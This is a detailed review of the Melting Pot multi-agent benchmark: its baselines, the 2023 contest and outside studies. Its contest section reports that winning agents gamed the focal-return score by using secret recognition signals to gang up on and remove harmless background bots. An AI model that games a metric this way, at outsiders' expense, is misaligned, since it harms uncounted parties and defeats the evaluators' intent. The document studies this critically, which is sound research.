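ACB, last in 2021, now came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues suspect that the main reason is PopArt, a layer that rescales the quantities a network learns to predict. Returns in Melting Pot vary enormously between games, and in the 2021 tests they ranged from a few hundredths of a point in rock, paper, scissors to nearly a thousand in King of the Hill. An algorithm corrects its network in proportion to its prediction errors, so the same settings can produce tiny corrections in one game and very large ones in another. PopArt makes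 the corrections similar in size.

In 2021, only V-MPO had the PopArt layer. In 2022 all three had it, and ACB and V-MPO differed only in their loss, the formula that training tries to minimise. Much of V-MPO's lead in 2021 may therefore have come from PopArt.

But OPRE also gained PopArt, and it fell to last place. Agapiou and colleagues offer several possible reasons. PopArt may have helped ACB more, and the new scenarios may be harder for OPRE. The researchers also averaged what OPRE's critic sees of its co-players, which is a crude way to handle groups. They had moved training to different hardware and retuned the algorithms' settings between the two versions, too. With so many changes at once, the comparison can't show how much PopArt contributed.

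The prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they were again the only ones to learn Clean Up. Stag Hunt, a main example of their weakness in 2021, was now among the games where they did best, along with the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest.

The choice of bots may explain much of this change. In 2021, every Stag Hunt scenario with bots put one or two focal agents among six or seven bots. The 2022 version added scenarios where five focal agents meet three bots, so the agents mostly play with partners they know. It also added a two-player Stag Hunt with ten scenarios, and the partner always hunts hare in only one of them. In several others, the partner cooperates as long as the focal agent does. Training for the two-player games also changed, with five agents learning together and each practising with several partners. The 2021 finding still shows that cooperative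 training can leave agents helpless among some strangers, but how often this happens in the tests depends on which bots the designers choose.

Every algorithm scored close to random in Collaborative Cooking, Capture the Flag and the rock, paper, scissors games. In most other games, the scores were above random but had a lot of room for improvement.

### Scores that mislead

Melting Pot's scores from 0 to 1 are easy to interpret if the random agent is at the bottom of the scale and the exploiter, which trains on the test itself, gets close to the best possible result. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. For five of these, all in two-player rock, paper, scissors, they trained an OPRE agent as a replacement exploiter, and it did well.

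In Clean Up, the exploiters fail because they are selfish. In King of the Hill, they face strong bots from the start and never begin to make progress, whereas agents that train together face opponents that improve at the same pace.

When the exploiter fails, the best of the agents under test gets the full score of 1, even if its result is poor. In the 2021 Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiter picked no apples. The prosocial V-MPO agents scored 1 by picking 28.4 each, although they had picked more than six times as many in training.

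In the cooking games, the random agent did better than any other agent in scenarios that pair the focal agents with a competent bot. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the bot's way, while the trained agents interfered. There were signs of this in the 2021 results, where a random agent that joined three bots in a kitchen averaged 198.6 points, compared with 125.0 for a selfish V-MPO agent. Nearly all of those points must have come from the bots' work.

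The trained agents cooked poorly because they got no extra rewards for partial progress. They had to put tomatoes in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it, and agents that start out acting at random rarely complete the whole sequence. Most earlier research on similar games rewarded the intermediate steps. Agapiou and colleagues left these rewards out even in training so that they could treat all the games alike, and they say this is why the scores look so low. The near-random results are therefore little evidence of whether these algorithms could learn to cooperate in a kitchen once they knew how to cook.

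Coins is the most misleading case, because its scores looked good. Two players collect coins of two colours, one colour for each player. Any coin gives the player who takes it 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2. If both take every coin they find, about half of the coins each one takes belong to the other. Per coin, the pair gains on average

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 0$$

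points, so both players end up near zero. If each takes only its own colour, both do well.

The random agent's return in Coins was a large negative number. Suppose it averaged −100 and the best agent averaged 10. An agent that defects all the time and ends up at zero would then score

$$\frac{0 + 100}{10 + 100} \approx 0.91.$$

These numbers are invented, but the real scores were inflated in the same way. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate, though someone who saw only the scores could easily have thought they had.

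### How far to trust the baselines

Agapiou and colleagues warn against treating their results as a definitive statement about any algorithm. They did not tune each one carefully or aim for the best possible performance, and they describe the results as a "reasonable performance ballpark of off-the-shelf RL methods". They tuned on a limited set of substrates and never on the test scores, which kept the tests fair. The results don't show how well any of the algorithms could do with more effort.

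Failures in these experiments are therefore weaker evidence than successes. Prosocial V-MPO agents learned to clean the river, so reinforcement learning can produce this behavior in Melting Pot. The selfish agents' failure shows only that these three algorithms, with these settings, did not learn to do so. Another selfish learner might, for instance by using the beam to punish free riders.

The rankings are even less reliable. Leibo and colleagues point out that an overall ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the total, and the 2022 version has about three times as many scenarios. In 2021 they also did only one training run per substrate, so a small difference, such as 26.0 against 29.8 points in Stag Hunt training, could be due to chance. The prosocial agents' low scores among hare hunters are less likely to be due to chance, since they occurred with all three algorithms.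 With V-MPO, for example, prosocial agents averaged 3.7 points there and selfish ones 20.8.

Researchers who use these baselines for comparison can also expect to improve on them easily. Agapiou and colleagues encourage researchers to run their own baselines, and some entries to the 2023 contest hosted by AIcrowd (2023) beat baselines of this kind.

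## The 2023 Melting Pot contest

The contest ran in the autumn of 2023. Researchers from MIT, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind organised it and offered $10,000 in prizes. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that over 600 people took part in more than 100 teams. The winning team wrote its agents' behaviour by hand, without machine learning. In two of the four games, its agents began with a routine that showed them which other players were on their side.

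### Games, phases and scoring

The organisers wanted a small, varied set of games that agents could solve and that called for cooperation. They chose Allelopathic Harvest with 16 players, Clean Up with seven, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix with eight, and Territory: Rooms with nine. The Prisoner's Dilemma game works like Melting Pot's Stag Hunt, with green objects for cooperation and red ones for defection.

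Qin, Deng and Deng's team placed second overall and did well in Territory: Rooms, whose rules they describe in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (2024). Each player starts in its own room and claims walls by touching them or firing a claiming beam. A claimed wall gives its owner rewards at random times. A separate zapping beam permanently destroys a wall after two hits. It can also remove a player for the rest of the game, which frees that player's walls for others to claim.

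The contest had three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes of each scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | all 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Teams had the code for the public scenarios, including the bots, and could use it however they liked. They never saw the code for the held-out scenarios, but for ten days they received scores on 12 of them, almost a quarter of the final test, and could adjust their agents in response. Each team then picked up to three of its entries for the final, and the best one counted.

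AIcrowd scored each entry in each scenario, with 0 for the worst published baseline and 1 for the best. An entry could score below 0 or above 1. AIcrowd averaged the scores within each game and then averaged the four game scores, so each game had equal weight however many scenarios it had.

Eight teams scored above 1, but this is weak evidence of an advance on the published results because the baselines were easy to beat. At least one of the eight entries was a set of hand-written rules, so its score is little evidence of progress in learning algorithms.

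### The definition behind the score

Trivedi and colleagues turn the informal definition of cooperative intelligence into a formula:

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}\big(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S\big)\, dP(S).$$

$F$ is a team's method for producing agents, and $F(\mathcal{M})$ is the resulting focal population for the substrate $\mathcal{M}$. $\bar{R}$ is that population's focal per-capita return in scenario $S$, and $P$ gives each scenario a weight. The integral is a weighted average of these returns over scenarios that the organisers expected to elicit cooperation.

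Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the total return of all $N$ players, bots included:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

The organisers used this quantity only to choose scenarios, and it does not appear in the formula for $CI$. They kept scenarios in which an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation made a stronger claim when it announced the contest, telling entrants that agents *must* cooperate to attain a high per-capita return.

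In one of the public scenarios, a Prisoner's Dilemma with bots that always cooperate, an agent can do reasonably well while promoting welfare, but it scores higher by exploiting the bots.

### How the leading teams played

The contest's web page asked for creative solutions in multi-agent reinforcement learning. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023), however, let participants design agents in any way they preferred, as long as the agents did not connect to anything outside during the evaluation. Five of the leading teams took these approaches:

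| Team | Where the behaviour came from | How the agents recognised their own side |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows (first place) | Hand-written rules | Opening moves in Territory: Rooms, a line-up in Clean Up |
| rookie (second place) | Neural networks combined with hand-written strategies | A pattern of painted walls in Territory: Rooms, a change of colour in Allelopathic Harvest |
| Tess-v1 | Reinforcement learning with custom rewards | No signal, but a reward for removing players that planted any berry except red |
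| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | A line-up in Clean Up |
| MeltingTeam | Reinforcement learning with custom rewards | None, although the team would have liked one |

Marlshmallows' agents start Clean Up by lining up at the west wall. At step 35, the two agents closest to the water become cleaners and the others pick apples for the rest of the game. A cleaner goes to the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen enough other players in the water. One cleaner needs to see two and the other three, so they are unlikely to both leave for that reason at the same time. A cleaner returns to the river when it has seen no apples for three steps. monkey_king's agents also line up, and divide the jobs according to how many of them are in the line.

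Marlshmallows gave every agent the same program and let position decide who does what. This works with any number of copies and removes the risk that a random draw of focal agents contains no cleaners. The agents divide the work during the episode, as Leibo and colleagues wanted, but they use a routine that unfamiliar agents don't know.

Qin and colleagues' team, rookie, used more machine learning. They labelled the contents of 1,000 randomly chosen frames by hand and trained a network to recognise what stands on each square of the image. For the agents' decisions they used value decomposition, a method that trains a team on its summed reward. Each agent $i$ estimates the value $Q_i$ of its own actions, and training adjusts the estimates so that their sum,

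$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i,$$

predicts the team's reward. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest value without consulting the others, and the sum is as high as possible too.

They also added a few simple bots to the training, for example one greedy bot alongside four learners in Clean Up, so that the agents would encounter players that didn't cooperate. They reported doing best in Clean Up and Territory: Rooms. In Allelopathic Harvest, they had swapped the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day.

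The other two teams that relied on learning changed the rewards. MeltingTeam gave its Clean Up agents the average reward of the whole group, like the prosocial agents in the developers' experiments, plus a small bonus for each polluted square they cleaned. Tess-v1 rewarded its agents in Allelopathic Harvest for planting red berries and for removing players who planted other colours. When the agents trained only with one another, everyone soon planted red, and the agents forgot that removing opponents earned a reward. The team then trained four learners among twelve agents that acted at random, so there were always opponents to remove.

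### Why hand-written rules won

Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons: the games have simple rules that a person can understand, and the programmers could repeatedly watch their agents, spot a weakness and fix it. The researchers think trained agents would have had a better chance in more complex games.

A programmer also starts with knowledge that a learner has to find. The fact that cleaning the river makes apples grow is in the game's description, but the developers' selfish learners never discovered it. The picture is also fairly easy for a program to interpret, because it is a grid of 11 by 11 squares, each 8 by 8 pixels. monkey_king's program identified what was in each square by checking the colours of a few pixels.

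Rules that a team had tuned by hand on the public scenarios probably also benefited from the similarity between those scenarios and the held-out ones. Trivedi and colleagues say the two sets may have been more alike than they had anticipated.

### Cooperation within the group, at the outsiders' expense

After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues compared what the focal agents earned with what the bots earned, and watched videos of the top 12 entries. When focal agents earned high returns, the bots often earned low ones. The problem was worse with hand-written agents than with trained ones. In one recorded game of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents remove the only bot, then share the territory.

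An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive behind this. Suppose two focal agents and a bot each hold walls worth 100 points over the rest of the game. An attack removes one player, destroys walls worth 40 points, and leaves walls worth 60 for others to claim.

| What happens | Focal agent A | Focal agent B | Bot | Focal per-capita return | Total for all players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
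| Everybody keeps the peace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| A and B remove the bot and share its walls | 130 | 130 | 0 | 130 | 260 |
| A removes B and takes its walls | 160 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 260 |

The two attacks do the same damage to the group as a whole. The contest score goes up by 30% in the first case and down by 20% in the second, because B's loss counts and the bot's does not. More generally, if $m$ focal agents take over a bot's territory worth $T$ and destroy a part of it worth $D$, their average return changes by

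$$\frac{T - D}{m},$$

while the total for all players falls by $D$. Any attack that destroys less than it captures therefore raises the score, even though it makes the group poorer.

An agent that attacks everyone loses much of this advantage, since it also attacks its own side. Agents score highest if they can tell teammates from bots, so a team has a strong reason to build a recognition signal. Marlshmallows' agents begin Territory: Rooms by rotating and firing the claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and they treat any neighbour that doesn't do the same as a bot. Because an agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, any two agents that meet later fire the claiming beam to identify themselves. Some bots also fire this beam often, so the agents treat any player that fires it more than eight times as a bot, since a teammate has only eight other players to identify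 itself to. At step 70 they start breaking through walls to take territory that is unclaimed or belongs to bots, and they shoot the bots they can reach.

Some of these attacks may have been reasonable, because the public scenarios for this game include bots that attack others, and removing an aggressor is a kind of self-defence. But the scenarios also include bots that do nothing, and Marlshmallows' rules target every background player in reach, whether or not it is aggressive.

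The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a milder case in Clean Up, with bots that clean the river if a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents line up to find out who is who, clean just enough to get the bots cleaning, and then switch permanently to eating apples. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily anti-social, but it leaves the bots with the less rewarding job, which again is not reflected in the score.

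The organisers, Trivedi and colleagues, wrote in the programme for the contest's NeurIPS session that one goal was to see what kinds of solutions the current definitions of cooperative intelligence lead to.

### Capability profiles

The two top teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others, which a single ranking hides. To describe such differences, the organisers labelled each scenario with 16 tags for what it requires of an agent, such as defending itself or being flexible. The published analysis uses four of these tags (resident, visitor, defence and flexibility) together with the four games.

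It covers eight entries and estimates eight abilities for each of them, one for each tag and each game. The method, which its inventors call a measurement layout, compares each ability $a_k$ with the corresponding demand $d_k$ of a scenario:

$$\text{predicted score} = \text{noise} \times \prod_{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_k - d_k)}}.$$

Each factor is between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 if ability and demand are equal, 0.88 if the ability is 2 higher and 0.12 if it is 2 lower. An agent that just meets two demands gets $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. One that exceeds the first by 2 and falls short of the second by 2 gets $0.88 \times 0.12 \approx 0.11$, although its abilities are just as high on average. In this model, a strength in one ability therefore makes up only partly for a weakness in another.

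An entry's abilities can't be observed directly, so Bayesian inference estimates them from its 51 scores by finding the values that would make those scores likely.

The profiles show some differences that the ranking hides. The winning entry, from Marlshmallows, scores well on the visitor, defence and flexibility abilities but is the worst of the eight at the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents look for red objects first, and red stands for defection, so they usually defect on everyone, including their own copies, which leaves both copies worse off. A team that finished much lower had the best ability in Allelopathic Harvest.

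All eight entries have low values for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Allelopathic Harvest. The low values in Allelopathic Harvest are likely because Marlshmallows, monkey_king, Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam all decided in advance to plant red berries. Such agents cannot go along with a population that plants green, which one of the public scenarios requires. MeltingTeam wanted to reward planting whichever colour was dominant but ran out of time.

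Trivedi and colleagues tested the measurement layout by fitting it to 90% of each entry's scores and predicting the other 10%, and repeated this three times. They compared it with two alternatives. One predicts the entry's average score everywhere, as a ranking in effect does. The other, the assessor, is a standard machine-learning model that predicts well but doesn't estimate abilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared errors for the eight entries average about 0.055 for the simple average, 0.026 for the measurement layout and 0.013 for the assessor. (The paper prints 0.042 instead of 0.055, which doesn't match its own column.) The square roots of these averages give typical errors of about 0.23, 0.16 and 0.11.

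So the profiles carry information that the average score lacks, though they don't capture everything in the data. The evidence is thin because each entry had only about five test scenarios per round, and nearly half of the improvement comes from a single entry, whose error fell from 0.120 to 0.012. The estimates of individual abilities are even less certain, because the model estimates eight of them from 51 scores, and a high value for one can compensate for a low value for another.

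The profiles also have the same weakness as the ranking. They are meant to explain the focal return, so an agent that increases its return by removing harmless neighbours looks more capable. An agent could get a high "defence" rating by fending off attackers or by shooting everyone before they can attack.

### Would the organisers' remedies have worked?

Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons, which they meant to apply to the next contest, on Concordia.

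They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for hand-written ones. The assumption has some logic, because agents that train only with their own group never meet strangers and so cannot learn to treat them worse. But a programmer can add this behaviour to a hand-written agent in a few lines of code.

A ban on hand-written agents would have removed the winner and monkey_king, and the remaining entries would probably have been less harmful on average. But Qin and colleagues attached hand-written recognition rules to trained networks, so a ban would have had to define how much scripting to allow. MeltingTeam, which trained all its agents, thought the ideal strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own side and defect against the bots. It settled for agents that always cooperate because the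 players were hard to distinguish using images alone, a problem that a team with more time might have solved.

The second lesson is about teams that won by excelling at a few games. Trivedi and colleagues say that ranking entries on their scores in each game would have prevented this. AIcrowd already averaged each team's scores across the games, so Trivedi and colleagues presumably mean combining ranks instead. That would make a difference because scores have no upper limit. Suppose one team scores 3.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0 in four games, and another scores 1.1 in each. The first team wins with an average of 1.2 against 1.1. But if ten teams take part, and the first team comes top in two games and last in two, its average rank is 5.5. The second team could beat it by coming third in every game.

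These numbers are made up, but the top two teams did have uneven results, so they might well have lost their places if the contest had used ranks. The organisers checked their ranking with an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. The order stayed the same, with smaller gaps. That check guards against freak episodes, but it doesn't settle whether a few strong games decided the result.

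Ranks would have done little for the bots, though, because within Territory: Rooms, agents that remove outsiders would still rank above agents that leave them alone. The organisers' other suggestion under this heading, more varied scenarios, has the same limitation. New kinds of bots could upset finely tuned rules, such as the number of steps after which a cleaner leaves the river, but not a recognition signal, which works against any bot that doesn't know it.

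The third lesson concerns the focal return, which caused the trouble because it was the only measure used. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that several measures of social welfare would have worked better. Such measures, including the bots' average return, were available before the contest. Agapiou and colleagues had objected to using the total return, but their objection doesn't apply to the four contest games because none of them is zero-sum.

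The organisers' choice of measure would have affected how the attack was scored. In the invented Territory example, the total falls from 300 to 260 when the focal agents remove the bot, so a ranking by total return would penalise the attack, but only for the broken walls. If the attackers captured everything intact, the total would stay at 300 and they would not be penalised for removing the bot. Trivedi and colleagues mention two other measures that they did not use. Rawlsian welfare is the return of the worst-off player, and it drops from 100 to 0 in either case. Nash welfare multiplies the players' returns, so it also drops to 0 when one player has nothing.

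The welfare measures also have a weakness when the bots behave badly. In Clean Up, a group can produce a high total by doing all the cleaning for free riders, but the organisers also wanted agents that others cannot easily exploit. The focal return measures that, which is a reason to use the welfare measures alongside it rather than in its place.

With a combined score, Marlshmallows' actual entry would probably have ranked lower, given how badly the bots did against hand-written agents. The team might still have won with a different entry. It tuned its rules to the score it was given, and its agents could already identify the outsiders, so it could have changed a few rules to leave peaceful outsiders alone.

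## Outside studies that use Melting Pot

Every team in the 2023 contest played the same four games and faced the same 51 hidden tests. Researchers who use Melting Pot for their own papers choose which games and tests to run, how long to train and which other agents to compare with. Some have used it to try out training methods, and others have had language models control the players. One group rebuilt nine of the games to run faster.

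### Training with earlier versions of the same agents

Agents that learn together improve at about the same pace, so they mostly train with partners of similar skill. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried to give them more varied partners without designing new bots. Their method, ranked policy memory, brings back earlier versions of the agents as partners.

After each training update, the program saves a copy of the agents' policies and groups it by the return they earned, rounded down to a multiple of a fixed interval. With an interval of 1, which Qiu and colleagues used in Stag Hunt, policies that earned 12.7 go into the group for 12. At the start of each episode, the program has a 50% chance of replacing every player's policy with a saved one. For each player, it draws a group at random, then a policy from that group. Weak, middling and strong policies can therefore play in the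 same game, and the current policy learns from the record of that game.

Drawing a group first matters because bad policies pile up early in training. Suppose the memory holds 900 policies in 15 groups, and 600 of the policies are in the lowest group. A simple random draw would pick one of these weak policies two times in three, while a draw by group would pick one once in fifteen. Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods and found that in Pure Coordination, where two players score only if they have collected the same colour, the agents averaged 0.76 points with groups and 0.22 without. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the difference was small, 10.56 against 9.78.

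They tested the method on six Melting Pot games, with one scenario for each. It builds on MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training groups of agents, and its returns were on average about 402% higher than MAPPO's. A single game in which MAPPO scored close to zero can dominate an average of percentages. For example, if one return rose from 0.1 to 0.76 (660%) and another from 10 to 11 (10%), the average gain would be 335%. MAPPO did score poorly in several of the six games.

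A larger problem is that three of the six scenarios reward agents for taking advantage of unfamiliar, generous bots. Focal agents do best by being aggressive towards bots that always yield (Chicken), defecting on bots that cooperate (the Prisoner's Dilemma) or leaving the bots to do all the cleaning (Clean Up). Higher scores in these scenarios therefore don't mean that agents cooperate better.

Qiu and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an agent that has learned to hunt stag and then meets a partner who only hunts hare. But in the scenario they chose for Stag Hunt, all seven bots hunt stag. They did not run the scenario with hare hunters, which had caused trouble for the developers' prosocial agents.

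The results also depend on the interval. Making it ten times wider cut the Pure Coordination result from 0.76 to 0.40, and Qiu and colleagues say that finding the right value takes several attempts. Their published comparison of intervals uses returns from the test scenarios. If they also chose the final intervals this way, the test scenarios gave the agents some indirect help.

### Learning from less experience

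The developers gave each agent a billion steps of practice, which isn't feasible when the simulation is slow or expensive. *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) adapts a method that needs far less practice. Each agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action, and then practises on those predictions.

Such predictions are unreliable when the result depends on another agent. For example, a cook who cannot see what the other cook is doing cannot predict when a plate will arrive. In CoDreamer, agents within a certain distance exchange messages that they learn to compose during training. Some messages improve the agents' predictions, and others help them choose their actions.

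Toledo and Prorok tested CoDreamer on Daycare, Cooperative Mining and two of the kitchens. They allowed 500,000 steps of real experience, compared with the billion that Melting Pot's developers used. On a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of the CoDreamer runs came close to 1. Agents that had world models but couldn't exchange messages did less well. Agents trained with independent PPO, a standard algorithm without a world model, never scored above 0.1.

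These results concern how fast players learn with familiar partners. Toledo and Prorok replaced the players' separate rewards with the sum of everyone's rewards, so the players had no conflicting interests. They also left out the test scenarios, saying that they were studying cooperative performance rather than generalization to new partners.

CoDreamer might even make it harder for agents to deal with strangers, since Melting Pot's bots do not send messages. A CoDreamer agent with nobody in range works like one without communication, so it would not fail completely, but the experiments do not show how well it would do.

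### Language models in Commons Harvest

Two studies from 2024 translated Melting Pot into text for their language-model agents instead of showing them the game's images. The translation gave the agents a good deal of help.

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) used Commons Harvest in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*. They first considered showing the map as a grid of symbols, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble working out where things were. They then wrote a program that describes each nearby object in a sentence with its coordinates, such as an apple at position [9, 20] that belongs to tree 6. They also told the agents in advance how apples regrow, which reinforcement-learning agents have to discover by playing.

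Each agent had a scaffold with a memory and separate prompts for planning, reflecting on past events and choosing an action. GPT-4 chose the actions and GPT-3.5 did most of the rest. The available actions were broad, such as exploring, going to a position or immobilising another player, and ordinary code converted them into individual steps.

In the main experiment, groups of three such agents shared a map with six trees. Mosquera and colleagues told some groups to be cooperative, told others to be selfish, and gave the rest no personality. They ran ten simulations of each condition. The groups without a personality earned the most, and the cooperative groups earned the least.

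Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to attacks. Agents told to cooperate rarely attacked anyone, as if cooperation meant only being peaceful. In this game, an attack removes a player for five steps. Attacking is the only way to restrain someone who overharvests, and it also somewhat reduces harvesting. The instruction to cooperate had little effect on the decision that matters most for the commons, which is whether to take a tree's last apple. When that apple was the nearest one, agents moved towards it about equally often under every personality.

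In another experiment, the researchers told everyone that one agent, Pedro, was selfish, and the other two agents directed 86% of their attacks at him. This shows that the agents could act on a reputation they were given, but not that they could have learned Pedro was selfish by watching him.

The only comparison with trained agents comes from a test with two language-model agents and two of Melting Pot's bots, which harvest greedily and attack others. The bots earned more on average, although in half of the simulations at least one language-model agent outscored a bot. It is unclear which group damaged the trees more, because the paper's text contradicts the caption of the relevant chart. The test's results cannot be compared with the official scores, because it used a different mix of players and gave the bots one move for every two by the language-model agents.

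### An agent that guesses its partner's strategy

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) stayed much closer to the official tests in *Hypothetical Minds*. They ran all 30 version 2.0 scenarios for four substrates: a two-player and an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors, a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and a kitchen whose two cooks have different advantages.

Their program compares each grid square in the game image with examples the researchers labelled by hand, then lists the coordinates of every object the agent can see. The prompts explain the rules. The language model picks a strategy and short-term goals, and a standard route-finding algorithm moves the player.

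The distinctive part is how the agent works out what kind of partner it has. After each encounter, the language model proposes a hypothesis in plain English, such as that the opponent always plays rock. The agent uses its best hypotheses to predict the opponent's next choice, and updates the value $V$ of each one according to the result:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Starting from zero, a hypothesis that keeps being right reaches 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. The agent accepts it once the value reaches 0.7, so after four correct predictions in a row. Because the value can never exceed 1, a single mistake pushes it down to 0.4 or lower, and the agent starts considering alternatives again. This suits opponents that change their strategy partway through a game.

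The table shows average rewards from some of the scenarios, with GPT-4 as the language model. Cross and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves, and the OPRE results come from the developers' experiments.

| Partner or opponent | Hypothetical Minds | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors: always plays rock | 50.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Rock, paper, scissors: plays whatever beats the agent's last choice | 23.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
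| Cooking: skilled partner | 628.3 | 244.0 | 21.5 |
| Cooking: partner that never moves | 426.8 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: usually cooperates | 78.7 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: usually defects | 21.9 | 9.1 | 34.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: copies the agent's last choice | 52.5 | 15.4 | 37.4 |

The second row requires the agent to anticipate its opponent's next move. If the agent has just played rock, the opponent will play paper, so the agent should switch to scissors, then to paper, then back to rock. The language-model agent managed this, but neither trained agent did.

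In Cross and colleagues' results, their agent, Hypothetical Minds, beat the reinforcement-learning baselines in three of four environments, although one part of their paper claims all four. The exception was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where OPRE averaged 48.8 points over the ten scenarios and Hypothetical Minds averaged 40.8. They suspect that OPRE collects objects more efficiently, since their agent often crosses the map for something it could have found nearby. They also scaled their agents' rewards to 1,200 steps because the games vary in length, so comparisons with other papers' results need some caution.

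The three wins over reinforcement learning are also less impressive than they look. The developers' baselines had scored close to random in rock-paper-scissors and cooking, so the OPRE agents in those games had hardly learned to play, let alone to read an opponent. OPRE came out ahead in the one game of the four where the developers' agents had clearly learned something.

The comparison does show that a language model with a good scaffold can adapt to an unfamiliar partner within a single game, without any training on it. The choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B in every game where Cross and colleagues compared them. These models are several generations old, as are the ones Mosquera and colleagues used, so current models may not have the same difficulties with maps and routes.

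All 30 scenarios have a single focal agent, so Hypothetical Minds never played with a copy of itself. The results do not show whether a group of these agents would look after a shared resource. Mosquera and colleagues tested several language-model agents together, but with a different scaffold and only a few trained opponents.

### A faster copy of the games

The computation needed for training is a practical obstacle to using Melting Pot. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), including Joel Leibo of the original team, rebuilt nine Melting Pot games to run on graphics processors. The games are Coins, Clean Up, three versions of Commons Harvest, a cooperative mining game, a mushroom-picking game, a gift-giving game and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

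The rebuilt games are faster because thousands of copies run at once. A single copy of the rebuilt Clean Up runs about 1,100 steps per second, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 copies together run about 610,000. On a machine with one graphics processor and 14 processor cores, a billion steps of training in the rebuilt Coins takes less than three hours. The same training in the original takes about 150 hours with one common training library and 1,300 with another. For Clean Up, training is 50 to 140 times faster than in the original.

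Guo and colleagues kept Melting Pot's conflicts of interest and limited field of view but changed the maps. Their agents see an 11 by 11 grid of number codes instead of images, so they do not have to learn what an apple looks like. Melting Pot's bots take images as input and were trained on the original maps, so they cannot be used in this version without changes.

In the main experiments, agents play with the partners they trained with, and the researchers look at their returns and behaviour, such as how much of the river they clean. The researchers mix cooperative and selfish agents from separate training runs only to check that each game is a social dilemma. In Commons Harvest: Open, one selfish agent was enough to ruin the harvest for everyone.

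Faster training makes it practical to try many variations. Guo and colleagues varied how much weight an agent's reward gives to its co-players' rewards, and one result refines what the developers found about prosocial agents. A weight of 0 makes an agent selfish, and a weight of 1 makes it fully prosocial. The table shows the average returns.

| Weight of a co-player's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
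|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |

In Clean Up, partial reward sharing worked better than full sharing. Guo and colleagues think that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for an agent to tell which of its actions led to reward. The results varied a lot between runs (±340 at a weight of 0.5 and ±410 at 0.75), so the best weight is uncertain. In the commons, where agents need to hold back, full sharing worked best.

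Agents that do well in the rebuilt Clean Up could still lose most of their harvest to free riders, as the developers' prosocial agents did.

### What the results can be compared with

The developers ran their baselines on the whole suite, which now has more than 250 scenarios. None of these five studies came close.

| Study | Substrates | Official scenarios | What the agents receive | Trained agents in the comparison |
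|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 6 | 6 | Images | Several algorithms, trained by the researchers |
| Toledo and Prorok | 4 | 0 | Images and messages | Two algorithms, trained by the researchers |
| Mosquera and colleagues | 1 | 0 | Text | Bots from one official scenario |
| Cross and colleagues | 4 | 30 | Text | PPO, trained by the researchers, and the developers' OPRE |
| Guo and colleagues | 9, rebuilt | 0 | Number codes | Several algorithms, trained by the researchers |

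Time and money explain much of this. Guo and colleagues' machine took 150 hours to train for a billion steps on Coins, one of the simpler games. At that rate, training once on each of 50 substrates would take more than 300 days. Language-model agents need no training but are expensive to run. Cross and colleagues paid about $10 for a 45-minute game of 1,000 steps with GPT-4. Five games in each of 250 scenarios would have cost about $12,500 with one focal agent per game, and several times that in scenarios with more focal agents. Prices per word have changed since then, but the number of model calls is still a burden.

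When a study reports only a few tests, the choice of tests can decide which method looks better. Cross and colleagues' agent would have appeared far ahead of OPRE if they had reported only rock-paper-scissors and cooking, and behind it if they had reported only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Averaging raw rewards over all four games would not fix this, because cooking rewards run into the hundreds and would dominate the average.

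The baselines also differ, so a method that beats OPRE in one study might not beat the version used in another. Guo and colleagues note that the developers' implementations of A3C, V-MPO and OPRE are not public, so outside researchers have to write their own versions or copy published results. Qiu and colleagues built their OPRE on top of MAPPO and trained it for 200 million frames, while the Hypothetical Minds comparison uses the developers' own OPRE, trained for a billion steps.

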